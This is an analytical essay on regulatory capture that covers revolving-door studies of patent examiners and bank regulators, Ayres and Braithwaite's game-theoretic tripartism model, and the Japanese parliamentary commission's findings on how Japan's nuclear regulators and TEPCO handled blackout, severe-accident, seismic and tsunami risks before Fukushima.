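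The prospect of an industry job can affect a regulator's decisions without anyone proposing a bargain. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that a bribe requires an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can reveal. With job offers, both sides can learn from past behaviour and industry custom that leniency is rewarded. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) was supposed to check the recent work of examiners who left for banks they had examined. It carried out 16 of these reviews between 2015 and 2017, and one noted a possible ethics violation. The problem may be rare, or an unspoken understanding may not show up in examiners' working papers.

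The best evidence of such an effect comes from patents. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked more than a million US patent applications to the examiners who decided them and the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random among the examiners in a specialised unit, so examiners could not easily pick strong applications from firms they liked.

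Patent examiners who left for a law firm had granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to the firm that later hired them. Their grant rates were also 6.2–11% higher for other possible employers in the same postal district as that firm. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. It also appeared for firms near the examiner's old university, but only among examiners who later left. These two results make simple liking a poor explanation, since an examiner's fondness for a firm should not depend on the job market. The quality of the examiners' work also suffered, as patents granted to a future employer received 21–27% fewer citations from later patents, a common measure of a patent's value.

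Research on bank regulators has mostly pointed against the idea that they trade leniency for jobs. For *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) used a professional networking website to collect 34,064 career histories of people who had worked for American federal and state bank regulators. If regulators exchange leniency for jobs, fewer of them should move to banks when enforcement is severe. Comparing states and years, Lucca and colleagues found that more regulators left for private jobs when the harshest formal actions, such as withdrawing a bank's deposit insurance, were more common. This fits a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which banks pay for people who understand demanding rules. Regulators would then have a reason to make the rules complicated, which is a different problem from leniency.

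Lucca and colleagues call their test "admittedly naïve to some extent" and say that it cannot rule out distortions at a finer level. Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at that finer level, so both results may be right. Banks may hire more regulators in strict years while a particular examiner goes easy on a particular bank. Formal actions are also the part of supervision that the public can see, and an examiner would more likely do a bank a favour by not sending a notice.

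Patent examiners work apart from the firms they regulate and conduct much of the exchange over an application through formal submissions and replies, yet the job market still affected their decisions. This weakens the case against dialogue in particular, because a regulator that banned informal meetings would still employ people who wanted better-paid work in the industry.

Restricting regulators' moves to industry jobs also has drawbacks. Lucca and colleagues found that better-educated staff left regulation sooner, and that stays were getting shorter. About 88% of people who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, against 64% of those who started two decades later. Despite their findings, Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that a ban could deter talented people from joining, and that the hope of a good job may make examiners work harder. Eckstein, Granov and Shillo (2026), in *Leave the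 Door Open*, criticise the debate for treating all movement of staff as the same. A CLS Blue Sky Blog summary, *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), similarly notes that the desirability of such movement can vary between agencies. Nuclear inspectors and patent examiners differ enough that the size of the patent effect should not be assumed to apply to a safety regulator.

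### Why cooperation and capture grow from the same conditions

Braithwaite also worked on the theory of this problem with the legal scholar Ian Ayres, publishing it in 1991 under the name "tripartism" and again in their *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They treat enforcement as a game that a regulator and a company play repeatedly. The company can comply in good faith or evade. The regulator can be flexible, overlooking trivial breaches and giving time for repairs, or it can enforce every rule strictly. Each cell in the illustrative table below gives the regulator's payoff and then the company's.

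| | Company complies | Company evades |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator is flexible** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Regulator is strict** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the company and the regulator meet only once, the company does better by evading and the regulator does better by being strict, whatever the other does. Both end up with a payoff of 2, although each could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, game theory's standard example of two parties whose separate interests lead them to a result that both dislike.

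Cooperation can last if the two sides deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose each side cooperates until the other stops, and then never cooperates again. Let d be the chance that there will be another round. A company that always complies gets 3 in every round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − d). A company that evades gets 5 once and 2 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + 2d/(1 − d). Complying is at least as good when d is two-thirds or more, and the same calculation holds for the regulator. A nuclear operator and its regulator expect to deal with each other for decades, so their d is well above that threshold.

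However, repetition can support a worse arrangement just as well. Suppose the company makes leniency pleasant with easy access, friendly treatment and perhaps the prospect of a job. These favours cost the company 1 and are worth 4 to the official. When the company evades and the regulator is flexible, the official's payoff rises from 0 to 4 and the company's falls from 5 to 4, so both now prefer this to honest cooperation. The public bears the loss, but its payoff is not in the table. The official must trust that the favours will continue, and the company must trust that the leniency will, which they can do because they expect to meet again.

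For the same reason, the usual defences against capture also damage cooperation. Ayres and Braithwaite name three: limiting discretion, giving one agency several industries to oversee, and rotating staff. An inspector who will leave next year has little reason to exchange favours with the company or to build trust with it. Rotation may disrupt favours more than cooperation, though. If the agency keeps good records, a new inspector can honour its past understandings with the company, whereas the company usually loses the benefit of a personal favour when the inspector who received it leaves.

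### When an official defers

Let b be an official's benefit from keeping the relationship with a company smooth, p the chance that somebody exposes the official's leniency, and L the official's loss if that happens. An official who cares only about these things defers to the company when b is greater than p × L.

In the table, an official facing a company that evades gets 4 by deferring and 2 by being strict, so b is 2. If L is 50, again purely as an illustration, and p is 0.02, the expected loss from exposure is 1, and the official defers. If p is 0.1, the expected loss is 5, and the official enforces the rule. The decision changes when p passes 0.04. If p stayed at 0.02, the punishment L would have to rise above 100 for the official to enforce the rule.

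The inequality does not include the harm to the public, so the size of that harm affects the official's calculation only if it changes p or L. This matters most for rare disasters, because if only an accident would reveal the leniency, p is at most the chance that the accident happens while the official can still be blamed. The official also faces the temptation again with each decision, and the risk of exposure accumulates even if each deferral looks worthwhile. An official who defers 20 times, with a 2% chance of exposure each time, has about a one in three chance of being exposed at least once.

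The inequality describes an official who knows there is something to hide, not one who sincerely shares the company's outlook and so makes no such calculation. Also, b may include things the public wants, because a smooth relationship brings in information. For example, an inspector who lets a paperwork error pass so that engineers keep reporting cracked pipes may be serving the public well.

### A third party with access

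Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy is to add a third player, such as a trade union or an environmental group. It would have the right to see all the information the regulator sees, to join negotiations between the regulator and the company, and to take the company to court under the same law as the regulator.

In the example, access raises p. A group that reads the files and attends the meetings is far more likely than a journalist to notice that a required repair has vanished from the list. If p rises from 0.02 to 0.1, deferring is no longer worth it for the official. The company can foresee this, so it has no reason to pay for leniency, and both sides return to the original game, in which honest cooperation can last. The right to sue also matters because the company can no longer escape the law by winning over the regulator alone. The third party can also affect officials who don't make this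 calculation, by raising arguments that neither the company nor the regulator would have raised.

Ayres and Braithwaite argue that some forms of capture are desirable. For example, a regulator might drop a costly rule that protects nobody, and the company might do something more useful in return. Carpenter and Moss would not call this capture, because the public benefits. A third party at the meetings could help distinguish such a deal from a harmful one and defend it publicly afterwards.

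The third party also creates problems. If it punishes the official for any flexibility, even toward companies that comply, the official will always be strict and the company will have no reason to cooperate. If the company wins the group over, the public may be worse off, because the group's presence makes the arrangement look free of capture. To address this second danger, Ayres and Braithwaite propose letting rival groups compete for the seat. The article *Self-interest and responsive regulation* argues that they still underestimate how subtly interest groups exert influence, and that their proposals are unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare better.

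Giving full access to a group that can sue the company also conflicts with the promise of confidentiality. The company may share its engineers' doubts with an inspector but not with such a group. Full access could therefore reduce the information that made dialogue worth having, and the model does not show how much would be lost. Ayres and Braithwaite described their case as purely theoretical and called for practical trials to find out where it holds.

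## What the Japanese parliament's inquiry found about the regulator and TEPCO

In the two decades before the accident, Japan's nuclear regulators repeatedly learned of dangers, discussed them with the power companies and left them unaddressed. The commission based its finding of regulatory capture on these cases. Five bear directly on Fukushima Daiichi and concern long blackouts, severe accidents, earthquakes, tsunami and a set of American precautions against terrorism.

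The full report of the commission (NAIIC), *東京電力福島原子力発電所事故調査委員会 報告書* (2012), is in Japanese, and the English text is an executive summary. The two sometimes disagree, and the Japanese report is more exact about which agency did what. The English summary attributes the best-known episode, the one about blackouts, to an agency that did not exist at the time.

### The justification for ignoring long blackouts

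From 1977, Japan's design guidelines required a nuclear plant to withstand only a "short" station blackout, which officials took to mean 30 minutes or less. Designers could ignore longer blackouts, on the assumption that someone would have restored the grid or repaired a diesel generator by then. The NSC kept this rule when it revised the guidelines in 1990.

The United States, by contrast, adopted a rule on station blackouts in 1988. A study published in 1975 had identified them as an important cause of core damage, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, had concluded that a plant should be able to endure one for two to eight hours. Japan's NSC studied the foreign incidents and rules, and set up a working group to decide whether to change its own guidelines.

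The group's working papers record much of what happened next. Yoshimura, Miyashita and Kondo (2016) quote them at length in *準備書面１１*, a court brief for people suing the state and TEPCO over the accident. The brief gives one side's account, but it identifies each document, and the commission reported the same central fact.

Officials from the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), the predecessor of METI, sat on the working group. Employees of TEPCO and Kansai Electric Power, another large utility, attended almost every meeting as "outside cooperators". When the group drafted an outline of its report, both companies sent comments. Kansai Electric wrote that changing the design guidelines would go too far. TEPCO objected to the outline's conclusion, which was to consider adding blackouts to the guidelines. It called this unbalanced because blackouts were only one kind of severe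 accident, and proposed that the report instead look forward to the operators' own future efforts. At the next meeting, in August 1992, the group had a draft concluding that the guidelines did not need to change.

In papers for the group's ninth meeting, officials then asked the two industry participants to justify the 30-minute figure with data on the reliability of power supplies. They also asked them to explain why 30 minutes would still be enough in future, so that longer blackouts need not be considered. TEPCO answered that Japan's grid and diesel generators were very reliable, and that blackouts did not stand out in its calculations of the risk of core damage. It added that the American method would require Japanese plants to withstand a four-hour blackout, and that they could withstand one of at least five hours. According to Yoshimura and colleagues, the final report of June 1993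 repeated this answer almost word for word. In October the NSC decided not to publish the report.

NAIIC's English summary says that NISA told the operators they could ignore blackouts and then asked them for a rationale. But NISA did not exist until 2001, and the Japanese report names the NSC and gives the year as 1993. The mistake may have arisen because the commission had to extract the evidence from NISA.

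The correction matters because the two agencies had different relationships to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. NISA was part of the ministry, and critics often blame its leniency on that. The NSC was outside the ministry and existed to provide an independent second check, but it still let the companies take part in the meetings and let TEPCO write the argument.

A regulator has to ask a company how often its generators fail, and TEPCO's data may have been accurate. TEPCO was also entitled to comment on a draft. But the group also asked the companies to defend a conclusion that it had already reached and they had wanted. This episode therefore comes closest to meeting the test that Carpenter and Moss set for capture. The earlier outline provides a comparison, the change favoured the industry, and the companies' written objections came just before it. The papers do not prove that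 the objections caused the change, since officials may have had their own doubts.

TEPCO's five-hour figure also depended on the batteries working. Blackout planning did not cover the loss of direct current, which happened at reactors 1, 2 and 4 on 11 March. Damage to the core of reactor 1 began a little over three hours after the tsunami.

### Severe accidents and the federation's lobbying

The NSC applied similar reasoning to severe accidents in general. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, several countries studied how operators could limit the damage once a reactor core began to overheat, and some regulators started to require equipment and procedures for doing so. According to NAIIC, an NSC panel concluded in 1991 that such measures in Japan depended on the operators' "technical competency" and "expertise", and that no authority needed to regulate their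 details.

The NSC endorsed this position in May 1992, and MITI followed two months later. Yoshimura and colleagues quote the NSC as reasoning that Japan's existing safeguards had made severe accidents so unlikely that, from an engineering point of view, they could not realistically happen. The NSC "strongly encouraged" operators to prepare for them voluntarily.

Officials also had a legal reason to keep the severe-accident programme voluntary. Residents had been suing to stop nuclear plants since 1973, and in many of these cases the state had to defend its decision to license a reactor, which it did by telling the courts that the existing rules made the plants safe. People involved at the time told the government's Investigation Committee that a binding rule on severe accidents might have implied that the old rules were inadequate and the existing plants defective.

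Between 1994 and 2002, TEPCO developed measures for severe accidents that gave operators extra ways to get water into a reactor, such as through the firefighting system's pipes. In *シビアアクシデントへの備え* ("Preparing for severe accidents"), TEPCO acknowledges the criticism that these measures were inadequate because the industry had prepared them on its own initiative, and that they neglected earthquakes and tsunami. It says it had provided many layers of backup, and that the plant lost them all when the tsunami cut off the power.

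The commission specifically criticized Japan's planning for severe accidents. The plans covered only causes inside a plant, such as an operator's mistake or a faulty component, even though the country has frequent earthquakes and tsunami. Because the emergency equipment was voluntary, it did not have to meet the standards for ordinary safety equipment. It was meant for use when the ordinary equipment failed, but it was weaker and so likely to fail first.

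According to the Japanese report, the commission learned in its hearings that the NSC had known and accepted that Japan covered only three of the five layers of protection the International Atomic Energy Agency describes for a nuclear plant. Roughly, the first three layers prevent faults and control accidents that the designers foresaw, the fourth deals with severe accidents, and the fifth protects people outside the plant after a release of radiation.

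Around 2010 the regulators began to lean towards binding rules on severe accidents, as other countries had. FEPC, the federation of regional utilities, lobbied them hard to slow down. NAIIC describes FEPC as an unregulated lobbying association and the main channel through which the companies put their case to regulators and academics, and holds it partly responsible for the accident. The commission also examined how the industry had resisted new international recommendations on radiation protection and dealt with the experts in that field.

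In its negotiating papers, FEPC repeated that new rules must not cause the companies trouble in court or lead to back-fits that would reduce the running time of existing reactors. A back-fit is an upgrade that an existing plant must make to meet a new standard. Without back-fits, a stricter standard applies only to future plants.

Yoshimura and colleagues quote an internal FEPC document that records the response of NISA's director-general, who reportedly told the companies that NISA understood their position and did not intend to demand anything existing reactors could not achieve. The director-general added that both sides should proceed carefully with the risk of lawsuits in mind.

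The quotation comes from the industry's own notes, and lobbyists may exaggerate how sympathetically an official received them. The first half of the remark could also be prudence, since a rule that no plant can meet would close every plant at once. But by making this promise before the rule existed, NISA limited the rule to what the weakest existing reactors could meet. The second half is harder to defend, because a regulator that plans for lawsuits together with a company is acting as its co-defendant. Measures against severe accidents were still voluntary when the earthquake struck.

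### The back-check that TEPCO postponed

The dispute over earthquakes was about how to treat old reactors in light of new knowledge. When TEPCO applied to build reactors 1 to 3 in the late 1960s, seismologists thought the area had little earthquake activity, so the designers only had to ensure that the main safety functions would survive shaking of 265 gal. One gal is an acceleration of one centimetre per second squared, which makes 265 gal about 27% of the acceleration of gravity. NAIIC calls this remarkably low.

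The NSC issued seismic guidelines in 1981 and substantially revised them in 2006. NISA then told every operator to carry out a back-check, which means calculating whether an existing plant is strong enough to meet a new standard. It did not require a back-fit, which would have obliged operators to strengthen plants that fell short. According to the Japanese report, NISA also treated the back-check itself as voluntary work by the operators.

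In an interim report on reactor 5 in March 2008, TEPCO raised the assumed maximum shaking to 600 gal and declared the reactor safe at that level. But apart from the reactor building, it had assessed only seven of the many pieces of equipment that matter for safety. NISA accepted the report in 2009. That June, TEPCO submitted equally limited reports on the other five reactors.

TEPCO had said it would submit its final report in June 2009, but it never did. Managers internally postponed the date to January 2016. They already knew from the interim work that the plant needed many reinforcements to meet the new guidelines, but TEPCO had made none of them on reactors 1 to 3 when the earthquake struck. NISA also knew that the reinforcements were needed and late. It described the matter as one for the operator's own initiative, and the commission called this tacit consent.

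By postponing the seismic work, TEPCO delayed both the reinforcement of pipes and a formal assessment of the flood risk, because the final report would also have examined the danger from tsunami larger than the plant was designed for.

TEPCO set the new date internally, so no one outside could ask why the company needed more than six extra years. TEPCO could fairly say that it takes years to analyse thousands of pipes and supports in six ageing reactors, and a regulator might reasonably extend a deadline. But NISA could have extended this one openly and on conditions, such as requiring the most urgent reinforcements first.

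This case supports the charge of leniency well because the regulators set the standard themselves. The NSC had written the guidelines, and NISA had recognised that the plant needed work to meet them, so one can see that NISA retreated without deciding independently how strong a reactor should be. The evidence of industry pressure comes from earlier events. The commission concluded that the revised guidelines had been weakened before the NSC adopted them, and it traced how regulators had prepared the revision with the operators before public deliberations began. It blamed the electric companies as a group for stubbornly refusing back-fits.

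The back-check may not have decided the outcome on 11 March. After the accident, TEPCO and NISA confirmed through analyses that some of reactor 5's important pipes and pipe supports had not met the standard. TEPCO inspected them visually and saw no significant damage. The commission replied that a visual inspection could not rule out damage and gave no information about reactors 1 to 3, which are older. The shaking at the site had exceeded even the new assumption.

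### The tsunami warnings that went unrecorded

From 2006 on, NISA and TEPCO both knew that the plant could lose all power if a tsunami rose above the level of the site. They also knew that a tsunami higher than the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' estimate could disable the seawater pumps and damage the reactor cores. They had learned this partly through joint study meetings on flooding. According to the inquiry's report, they also knew they had no grounds for thinking a tsunami above site level sufficiently unlikely.

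NISA did not order TEPCO to take any specific action on the tsunami risk. It told operators to reconsider their assumptions about tsunami, but only orally, and TEPCO did not share the instruction properly within the company. The agency conducted its reviews in private and kept no records. NAIIC listed this first among its reasons for the lack of progress, because outsiders could not have known the true situation. Residents could not object, and seismologists could not point out that NISA and TEPCO were neglecting their research.

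The estimate itself was also open to question. The method for calculating tsunami heights carried the authority of independent expertise because it came from a professional body, the Society of Civil Engineers. But the commission found that the electric companies had been deeply and improperly involved in producing it, through an unclear process. NISA then made it the standard method without examining whether it was valid. In effect, the companies had influenced the standard by which the regulator would judge them. They could do this through a technical committee that few people outside the field would notice, before the method reached NISA and without having to persuade any of its officials.

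TEPCO also used probability selectively. To justify not building defences, it cited calculations, which the commission considered biased, showing that large tsunami were rare. But when a full probabilistic assessment might have required action, the company argued that such methods were too uncertain and put off its decision.

In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, where the reactor buildings stood about 10 metres above sea level. They based this on an official forecast that a great earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, the deep fault zone off the coast. TEPCO treated the figure as provisional, asked for further study of the method and built no new tsunami defences. It reported the calculation to NISA on 7 March 2011, four days before the earthquake.

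NISA could not have acted on a tsunami estimate that TEPCO withheld from it, which shifts some of the blame to TEPCO. Several years of close contact had not brought this most important fact to light. However, NISA had known since 2006 that a tsunami above 10 metres could disable the plant. That was reason enough to ask TEPCO how high a tsunami could be, and NISA's dependence on TEPCO for information does not excuse its failure to ask.

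TEPCO had an argument for waiting, since seismologists disagreed about the forecast and defences against a wave that might never come would have been expensive. NAIIC rejected this argument on the principle that managers should act on an undeniable danger before science has confirmed the details. TEPCO instead commissioned further studies and lobbied against stricter standards. The Japanese report includes a section on TEPCO's interference with the tsunami assessment by the government's earthquake research headquarters.

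TEPCO's internal risk system helps explain how the company could know about a danger for years without treating it as urgent. Its managers held central meetings on risks to the nuclear business, which covered lost public trust and reactor downtime but not severe accidents. TEPCO told the commission that safety did not belong in these meetings because the nuclear division dealt with it. When new research suggested that tsunami could be higher than expected, managers therefore saw a greater threat to the business, from possible reactor shutdowns or lost lawsuits, but not a greater danger to the people living nearby.

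### The American measures that stayed at NISA

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC ordered American nuclear plants to prepare for terrorism. Section B.5.b of the order, issued in February 2002, required every plant to have equipment and training for a total loss of power. Staff at Fukushima Daiichi faced that situation nine years later, after a tsunami, and had to improvise in the dark.

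NISA learned of the measures and kept the information to itself. NAIIC concluded that NISA could have protected defence-sensitive details, passed the necessary parts to the operators and required them to act. It judged that the accident might have been preventable if NISA had done this and TEPCO had put the measures in place.

In *福島原子力事故の総括および原子力安全改革プラン骨子*, the outline of a reform plan published in December 2012, TEPCO accepts part of the blame. It notes that there was officially no public information about B.5.b because it was an anti-terrorism measure. But it admits that it lacked a system for collecting, analysing and using foreign safety improvements, and should have followed them more closely.

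B.5.b may have been the most damaging of the five omissions, but it is the weakest evidence of capture. The industry could not have lobbied against measures it had never heard of. A regulator serving TEPCO's interests might have warned the company privately or asked for its views, as NISA did with other rules. The secrecy of the American order and NISA's general reluctance to learn from abroad explain its silence at least as well as capture does. In this case, more dialogue between NISA and TEPCO would have helped.

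### How the commission found out

Many of the decisions left little trace, and NAIIC blamed a system that let people excuse or conceal what they had done and escape responsibility by keeping no records. NISA kept no records of its tsunami reviews. The NSC kept its blackout report confidential, and TEPCO kept its new deadline for the back-check internal. Even during the accident, the government's emergency headquarters did not take minutes.

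The commission made more than 2,000 requests for documents to TEPCO, the regulators and others. It formally used its legal power to demand documents for 13 items. According to the Japanese report, it never had to ask the Diet to use the Diet's own investigative powers. The English summary says the commission obtained the blackout evidence from NISA through a "legislative right", so this was evidently the commission's own power to demand documents.

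The regulators had written down little, so part of the evidence about them came from notes the companies kept for their own use. FEPC recorded what it wanted and what officials replied. With only the agencies' files, an inquiry would have learned much less and could not have told a regulator that never discussed a rule with the industry from one that had agreed with the industry to drop it. The commission stated that without its investigation, many of the facts about the collusion might never have come out.

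The surviving evidence is therefore uneven. It includes the blackout papers, in which officials put an embarrassing request in writing, and FEPC's account of its lobbying. For tsunamis, there is only later testimony and some of TEPCO's material. The best-documented episode was therefore not necessarily the worst.

### Reactors that "will not be stopped"

The commission explained these episodes mainly by a shared interest. TEPCO feared that new rules would force it to stop existing reactors for upgrades, contradict its past assurances and weaken its position in court. The regulators had reason to fear the same things because they had approved the reactors, had told the public that nuclear safety was "guaranteed", and were defending their decisions in lawsuits. NAIIC concluded that both sides had put their organisations' interests ahead of public safety and had decided that the reactors "will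 not be stopped". They then looked for a compromise that would appear respectable and keep the reactors running.

Residents' lawsuits brought the regulator and TEPCO closer together, although Ayres and Braithwaite saw a third party's right to sue as a defence against capture. Many of the cases challenged the regulator's own licensing decisions, so every improvement to the rules could look like an admission that the plaintiffs had been right. Yoshimura and colleagues note that plaintiffs won only two of these cases before the accident and that higher courts overturned both, but the threat of losing was enough to push the two together. The plaintiffs also lacked the access to working papers that Ayres and Braithwaite's third party would have had.

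The regulators knew less about reactors than the companies did, and the commission concluded that TEPCO used this advantage to get rules postponed or softened. It also thought the regulators were too weak to overcome the resistance that the industry organised through FEPC, and that in some cases they adopted the form of regulation the industry proposed without changing it.

TEPCO's power also came from its ties to METI, which supervised the electricity business. NISA's dealings with TEPCO were part of a larger relationship in which the ministry and the company needed each other. The commission described TEPCO as strongly influencing energy policy and regulation while avoiding public responsibility, which it left to the officials. In the Japanese report, the commission compares TEPCO's management style to someone pulling strings behind the scenes.

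The commission described a reversal of roles, in which the regulated company came to control its regulators, and called this reversal the root cause of the accident. The English summary calls the relationship "a typical example of 'regulatory capture'", in which oversight "effectively ceases". The Japanese text also describes the regulators as captives of the industry, but the footnote that introduces the theory is more cautious and says the situation can also be explained as regulatory capture. The commission reached its conclusion about the reversal from the evidence and borrowed the term to describe it.

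It is more accurate to say that oversight continued until it threatened to stop a reactor than that it effectively ceased. NISA ordered the back-check, and by 2010 regulators were moving towards binding rules on severe accidents, which was why FEPC lobbied so hard.

The verdict also combines explanations that capture theory separates. In one passage, NAIIC attributes capture to the regulators' lack of expertise. Elsewhere it describes collusion, pressure from the companies, or regulators protecting themselves. A shortage of experts is not capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense unless the industry caused it. An agency that weakens a rule to protect its reputation in court has its own motive, and might do so without any pressure from companies. The blackout papers and FEPC's negotiating aims are evidence that the industry acted. In the cases of the back-check and the tsunami, the companies'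 conduct and the regulators' self-interest favored the same outcome, and the evidence does not fully separate their effects.

Some of the commission's findings describe safety measures held back by resistance within government, without industry involvement. In 2006 the NSC began to revise Japan's guidelines for nuclear emergencies to match new international standards on protecting residents. The revision stalled because of worries that it would alarm people who had always heard that the plants were safe, and that their alarm would endanger a plan to use plutonium fuel. The English summary attributes these worries to the NSC, but the Japanese report attributes them to NISA and says the NSC failed to overcome them. In another case, NISA wanted to prepare for an earthquake and a nuclear accident happening at the same time. Other government bodies and some of the local authorities that hosted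 plants objected to the burden, and NISA found no way forward.

These cases fit the wider history in the commission's Japanese foreword, which traces capture back to the years of rapid economic growth, when politicians, officials and business pursued nuclear power together as national policy. Officials spent their careers in a single organisation and rose by seniority, so following precedent and protecting that organisation became important duties. On this account, the regulators were not independent even at the start, because they and TEPCO were already part of the same project.

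The commission traced the root causes to "the organizational and regulatory systems that supported faulty rationales for decisions and actions" rather than to particular people, and warned that replacing officials or renaming agencies would not be enough. Its chairman, Kurokawa, added in the English summary that the result might well have been the same if other Japanese people had held the same posts.

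## Whether close contact caused the failure at Fukushima

The commission called the reversal of roles between TEPCO and its regulators the root cause of the accident. People who cite Fukushima against regulatory dialogue usually go further, claiming that informal contact led to capture and that capture caused the meltdowns. This is true only if the contact was close and private, if it made oversight too lenient towards the operators, and if stricter oversight would have prevented the meltdowns. There is good evidence that the contact was close and the oversight lenient, but much weaker evidence that the contact caused the leniency. Whether stricter oversight would have prevented the meltdowns depends on which precaution the regulators would have ordered.

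### Private contact and lenient oversight

*TEPCO and its governance*, the journalist Toshihiro Okuyama's chapter in the ten-year follow-up investigation, draws on evidence from the trials that followed the accident. This evidence suggests the contact was even closer than the commission knew. In February 2011 a NISA examiner told Makoto Takao, who managed TEPCO's tsunami group, that the agency might give operators instructions, depending on what government seismologists were about to publish. Takao told Sakae Muto, TEPCO's chief nuclear officer, who asked him to keep in touch with NISA at every level.

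On 3 March, officials at the education ministry, which ran the government's earthquake research headquarters, met privately with engineers from TEPCO and other utilities and showed them a draft forecast. The draft included a warning that huge tsunami had struck the coast of Miyagi and Fukushima several times. TEPCO's engineers said that people might misuse the text, and asked the officials to reword it because it implied that earthquakes like the great one of 869 had recurred. By 8 March the officials had added that there was too little data to tell whether such earthquakes had recurred.

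This episode is the clearest example in the case of a private request followed by a change in an official text. TEPCO says it only wanted the text to be accurate. The change cannot have contributed to the accident, because the earthquake struck three days later and the ministry's earthquake office did not regulate power plants.

The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), a study for the US National Academies, describes senior officials retiring into industry jobs and industry experts moving into government posts. NISA had too few technical specialists and relied on current or retired industry engineers to help write its rules. The Council found that TEPCO and its regulators had a weak safety culture. It also reported other investigators' conclusion that the regulators had been captured, but it took that conclusion largely from NAIIC and published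 analyses, so the study adds little independent evidence of capture.

Carpenter and Moss require critics who claim that oversight fell short to judge it by a standard they did not invent themselves. The regulators had such a standard, a rough goal that a reactor's containment, the structure that holds in radioactive material, should fail no more than about once in 100,000 years. In 2002 and 2004, TEPCO published estimates of 1.0 to 1.5 containment failures per 100 million years for reactors 1 to 4 at Fukushima Daiichi, roughly a thousandth of the rate the goal allowed. These estimates covered only faults that begin inside a plant, not earthquakes or tsunamis.

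TEPCO estimated tsunami risk separately. In 2004 it put the chance of a wave higher than the site of reactors 1 to 4 at slightly less than once in 100,000 years. By the end of 2010, according to Okuyama, its engineers may have known of a higher estimate, slightly less than once in 10,000 years. Some of them took it for granted that such a wave would flood the power supplies and almost certainly destroy the core. By the later estimate, the tsunami risk alone was nearly ten times the regulators' goal.

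These figures were rough, since they averaged the opinions of seismologists, tsunami researchers and TEPCO's own engineers, and TEPCO says the method was still under development in 2011. A regulator could reasonably have distrusted the exact number, but the regulators had seen some of the results. They also had a 2004 comparison of Japan's 29 boiling water reactors, in which these four had the highest estimated frequency of core damage, even without counting tsunami. NISA's failure to order any specific action on tsunami is therefore hard to defend by its own standards.

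### Other explanations for the leniency

Carpenter and Moss's last requirement is evidence that the industry acted to bring about the leniency and that its action had an appreciable effect. The blackout papers and the federation's lobbying show that the industry acted. The effect is harder to establish, because Japan's regulators had several other reasons to be lenient, and the other inquiries emphasised those.

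The government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations mostly described a weak agency. NISA had so few people and so much domestic administrative work that only a handful of its staff could work with foreign regulators. It knew that Japan's rules needed revising in light of international standards but mostly failed to revise them. Nuclear operators and the government both believed that a severe accident could never happen in Japan. On this account, NISA needed staff and expertise, whether or not it met TEPCO in private.

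*Lessons From Fukushima* (2013), a comparison of four of the inquiries, criticises the government's committee for not explaining where this belief came from and for ignoring the close ties between agencies and utilities. The omission is odd because the main opposition party, which had governed for most of the nuclear programme's history, had feared that an inquiry appointed by its rivals would blame its past governments, and had pushed for a separate one in parliament. The parliamentary inquiry was much harsher on that period.

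The former newspaper editor Yoichi Funabashi organised the first independent investigation, which gave the fullest account of the belief it called the "safety myth". Since the 1950s the state had promoted nuclear power as a dream energy source and told the public that it was safe. Officials and companies dismissed Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as irrelevant to Japan, whose technology they considered superior. They treated a fatal 1999 accident at a fuel plant in Tokaimura as the operator's own problem, and avoided evacuation drills that might alarm residents or deter towns from hosting reactors. The investigators also pointed to the utilities' large advantage over regulators in money and knowledge, and to a civil service that trained generalists.

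This account overlaps with cultural capture, because regulators and companies shared an outlook that suited the companies. But if the state created the myth to carry out its own policy, the industry did not have to persuade anyone, and the case does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test. The myth also can't explain everything, because companies that lobbied against back-fits for fear of shutdowns and lawsuits knew that a stricter examination might find faults in their reactors.

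The National Research Council stressed NISA's position inside METI, although the Japanese government had assured other countries in 2004 that the law substantially separated NISA's work from the promotion of nuclear power. But the NSC was also lenient, and it was outside METI, so a regulator did not have to be inside the ministry to be lenient. The NSC did work closely with the companies, so close contact remains a possible cause.

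Contact was not necessary for leniency either, since resistance inside the government had been enough to stall the new emergency guidelines. Japan had no nuclear regulator that kept its distance from the companies, so there is none to compare with NISA or the NSC. The evidence shows that the industry used its contact with regulators to influence decisions, but not how much stricter the same understaffed officials, with the same national policy, would have been without that contact.

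Kurokawa, the chairman of NAIIC, gave the broadest explanation in the preface to the English summary. He called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and traced it to habits he considered part of Japanese culture, such as obedience, reluctance to question authority and loyalty to the group. This passage was not in the Japanese version. Gerald Curtis, an American political scientist and specialist on Japan, objected in the *Financial Times* that blaming culture excuses the people who made the decisions, since others in the same posts might have acted differently. The objection is persuasive, because some Japanese engineers, including a few inside TEPCO, did act differently.

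### The decision inside TEPCO

In its first account of the accident, published in June 2012, TEPCO said that nobody could have anticipated such a tsunami, that its safety measures had passed government inspection, and that NISA should have told it about the American anti-terrorism measures. After the state took a majority of the company's shares, a group led by the engineer Takafumi Anegawa wrote a more critical account, published in March 2013. In it, the group admitted that waterproofing the battery rooms or providing backup power might have reduced the damage. TEPCO's public relations and planning departments had fiercely opposed the project, which they saw as a betrayal of former executives who might face lawsuits. In court, the company has continued to argue that its tsunami precautions were appropriate.

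Neither account explained how TEPCO shelved the 15.7-metre estimate. Prosecutors found out in 2012 and 2013, but the public learned only when the company's engineers testified at the criminal trial of three former executives, which began in 2017. In spring 2008, the tsunami group concluded that the plant needed much stronger defences to satisfy the back-check, and began to study a breakwater and a seawall. At a meeting on 31 July, Muto decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers for more research and to keep the old assumption in the meantime. Takao testified that he "lost heart", while the group's head saw the decision as a way to gain time.

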